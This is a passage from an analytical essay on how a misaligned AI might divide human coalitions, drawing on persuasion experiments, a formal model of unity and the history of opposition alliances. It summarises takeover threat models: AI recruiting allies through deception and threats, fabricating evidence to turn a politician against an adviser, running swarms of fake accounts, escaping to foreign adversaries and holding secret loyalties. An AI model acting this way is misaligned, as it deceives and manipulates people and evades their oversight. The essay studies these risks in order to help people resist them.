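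Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. These allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, making the danger hard for authorities to detect. The essay assumes that AI systems coordinate with one another and want to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could succeed. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, American intelligence agencies fear that a rogue AI might escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* argues that an AI unable to seize power directly would build a political movement of true believers and opportunists.

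*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes the closest parallel to a wedge tactic. An AI tries to convince a busy politician that a trusted adviser is disloyal. The politician has reason to listen because the AI has given good advice for months. A think-tank report and many letters from voters seem to confirm the charge, but the AI has fabricated or amplified much of this evidence. When the politician asks for the other side, the AI gives only the weakest arguments for it. The example deliberately assumes bad conditions, where nobody has taken precautions and different AI systems may cooperate in the lie.

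### When unity helps in a mathematical model

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model a conflict between two movements. One wants to restrict AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them. Its opponent is a movement of people and companies that favour replacement, not a misaligned AI. The movements fight a series of battles, and a divided movement survives until its opponent has defeated all its parts. If the workers' movement has *m* parts, and its opponent has *n* parts and *s* times its total strength, the workers win each battle with probability

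1 / (1 + *s* × *m* / *n*)

Splitting an opponent weakens each part, but it also means a single defeat no longer ends the conflict. The table applies the model to a fully united opponent (*n* = 1).

| Parts in the workers' movement | Chance of winning if the opponent is a quarter as strong | Chance of winning if the opponent is twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% |
| 2 | 86% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 17% |

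A divided movement does slightly better against the weaker opponent. Uniting in a single organization can be dangerous, as Cambodia's opposition learned when one court ruling dissolved its merged party. But splitting into three parts cuts a movement's chance of beating the stronger opponent in half, and Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

In their model, groups lose something by uniting, so they do it only if they think it will improve their chances enough. Those who consider the threat distant or the fight hopeless stay apart. The model leaves out the commitment problem that troubled many of the real coalitions, because every member gains equally from victory and nobody has to trust an ally with the presidency.

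### What the persuasion experiments found

An AI would need to influence people to divide them, and several large experiments have measured how well AI can influence people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model and rated it again. Compared with a control group, opinion moved 10.6 points towards the assigned position when the researchers told the models to rely on facts and evidence, and 8.3 points when they simply told them to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

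Tailoring the argument to each person made little difference. Giving some models information such as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. An AI can talk to millions of people separately, but this result casts doubt on the fear that it will persuade them by finding each person's psychological weaknesses.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. AI also outperformed professional canvassers, both at changing opinions and at persuading people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity.

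The advantage came largely from speed. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

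When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A brief change of opinion could still decide a vote as close as Koštunica's first-round majority. But an AI trying to keep groups apart for years would probably have to keep talking to them, and the experiments did not test repeated conversations over years.

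The participants were discussing policy with strangers, and nobody was trying to turn them against a friend or an ally. In Gandhi and Ong's Malaysian survey, learning that the DAP would lead the alliance was enough to put off many BERSATU supporters. This suggests that a real conflict of interest can divide allies without a clever argument. An AI might do the most damage by finding such conflicts and describing them accurately.

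### False crowds and mistaken expectations

An AI could also influence what people think others believe. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep the same identities over time, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. One operator might control thousands of these accounts. They could make a fringe opinion look like a majority view, or give each community a different version of events so that the communities find it harder to agree.

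This argument is about what could happen, and Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that limits it. During Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits of human-run operations. But producing more posts does not guarantee more readers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI does not obviously remove the limits of human attention.

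False impressions of public opinion could matter even if they changed nobody's own views. In the earlier tipping game, a 5 percent starting chance of victory was just enough to bring five opposition leaders into an alliance one after another. If false accounts convinced only the least demanding leader that the starting chance was zero, that leader would wait, and so would the other four. But the deception would fail if all five met and each agreed to join if the others did. The misled leader would then expect a 50 percent chance of victory, above the 15 percent he required. By analogy, groups facing an AI may be harder to divide if they make conditional promises together instead of each waiting for another to move.

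Human politicians may also use cheap AI persuasion to divide people. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models political elites who need majority support and finds that a single elite benefits from polarizing society, especially as persuasion becomes cheaper. Competition can weaken this incentive, because a rival can easily win back a polarized society. This might also apply to competing AI systems, but the model does not cover them.

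### Where the comparison with coalitions holds

A separate deal with an AI could tempt people for the same reasons such deals tempted opposition leaders. In the earlier example, staying in an alliance was worth 14.4 points to a junior partner. If an AI offers something worth 40 points, but the partner sees only a 30 percent chance that it will keep its word, the offer is worth 12 points and the partner should stay. Once an AI no longer needed its human allies, it might lose nothing by abandoning them, as Milošević's government abandoned Drašković.

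Paying allies in advance avoids this problem, as Kibaki's campaign in Kenya showed. Karnofsky imagines AI systems giving their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money. Some allies might not know they were dealing with a misaligned AI, so they would have no reason to ask whether it would betray them.

An AI could also weaken an alliance by making its members doubt one another's promises. But an outside enemy does not cause every division. In the breakup of Zajedno, the leaders were quarrelling before Milošević exploited the split. Governments competing for military advantage and companies competing for customers could likewise fail to cooperate against a dangerous AI even if it did nothing to divide them.

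Shared facts would help in both situations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that collective action depends on institutions for establishing facts and resolving disagreements. It recommends judging AI-generated falsehoods by their effect on coordination as well as their number. In Chile, the independent counts mattered partly because a right-wing party that had supported Pinochet accepted them. Evidence that an AI was deceiving people would probably be more convincing if organisations that distrusted each other had gathered it separately.

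### Where it breaks down

Elections gave opposition parties a deadline for agreeing and a result they could check. An AI might gain influence without any such event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. These institutions serve people partly because they depend on human work and participation, and AI could reduce that dependence. In such a process, people would struggle to tell when to form a coalition or whether it had won. They might also be unable to try again after a failure, whereas Kenya's opposition could lose twice before it won.

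The same AI might also advise every member of an alliance, whereas Milošević had to meet Drašković and Đinđić separately, and neither relied on him for briefing papers. In the example of the politician and the adviser, several sources that seem independent all lead back to one AI. Rival AI systems might expose a lie spread this way, but they might lack the information or the motive. Allies could partly protect themselves by meeting in person and comparing what they had heard, as Serbia's students did in their plenums, but they might arrive with the same false beliefs.

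The greatest difference is that an AI could replace the people whose refusal to obey has brought rulers down. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They warn that leaders might build an AI workforce loyal only to them, that AI systems might have secret loyalties, and that a few people might gain sole access to the most dangerous capabilities. They mainly worry about coups by humans, but a related essay, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that the threats largely apply to a takeover by AI itself as well.

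The promises and crowds that may have swayed Serbia's police commanders would have no effect on a machine that always obeyed the ruler. Strikes would also lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work. The Kolubara miners, for example, would have had much less power over Milošević.

The history of opposition coalitions is most relevant while an AI, or a ruler using one, still needs many people's cooperation, which is also when the danger may seem least urgent. Park and Tegmark describe a similar problem among workers. Those whose jobs are still safe have little reason to sacrifice for people already losing theirs, although they may need the same help later.

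### AI that helps people agree

AI might also make cooperation easier. Tessler and colleagues tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), through experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants in small groups wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together.

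The later persuasion experiments show that similar abilities can work in either direction. Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have used conversations with AI to persuade people both to reject conspiracy theories and to adopt them. They also suggest that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. An opposition with little money might benefit too, unless the government controlled access to the best systems.

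Agreeing on wording solves only part of a coalition's problem. Turkey's opposition alliance had a detailed joint programme in 2023 but still nearly broke apart over its candidate. An AI mediator might help parties compare candidates or draft a fairer division of posts, but it could not make the winner keep the agreement. The partners would also have to trust whoever supplied the mediator. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies can influence a debate by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even when both sides have equal access to the models.
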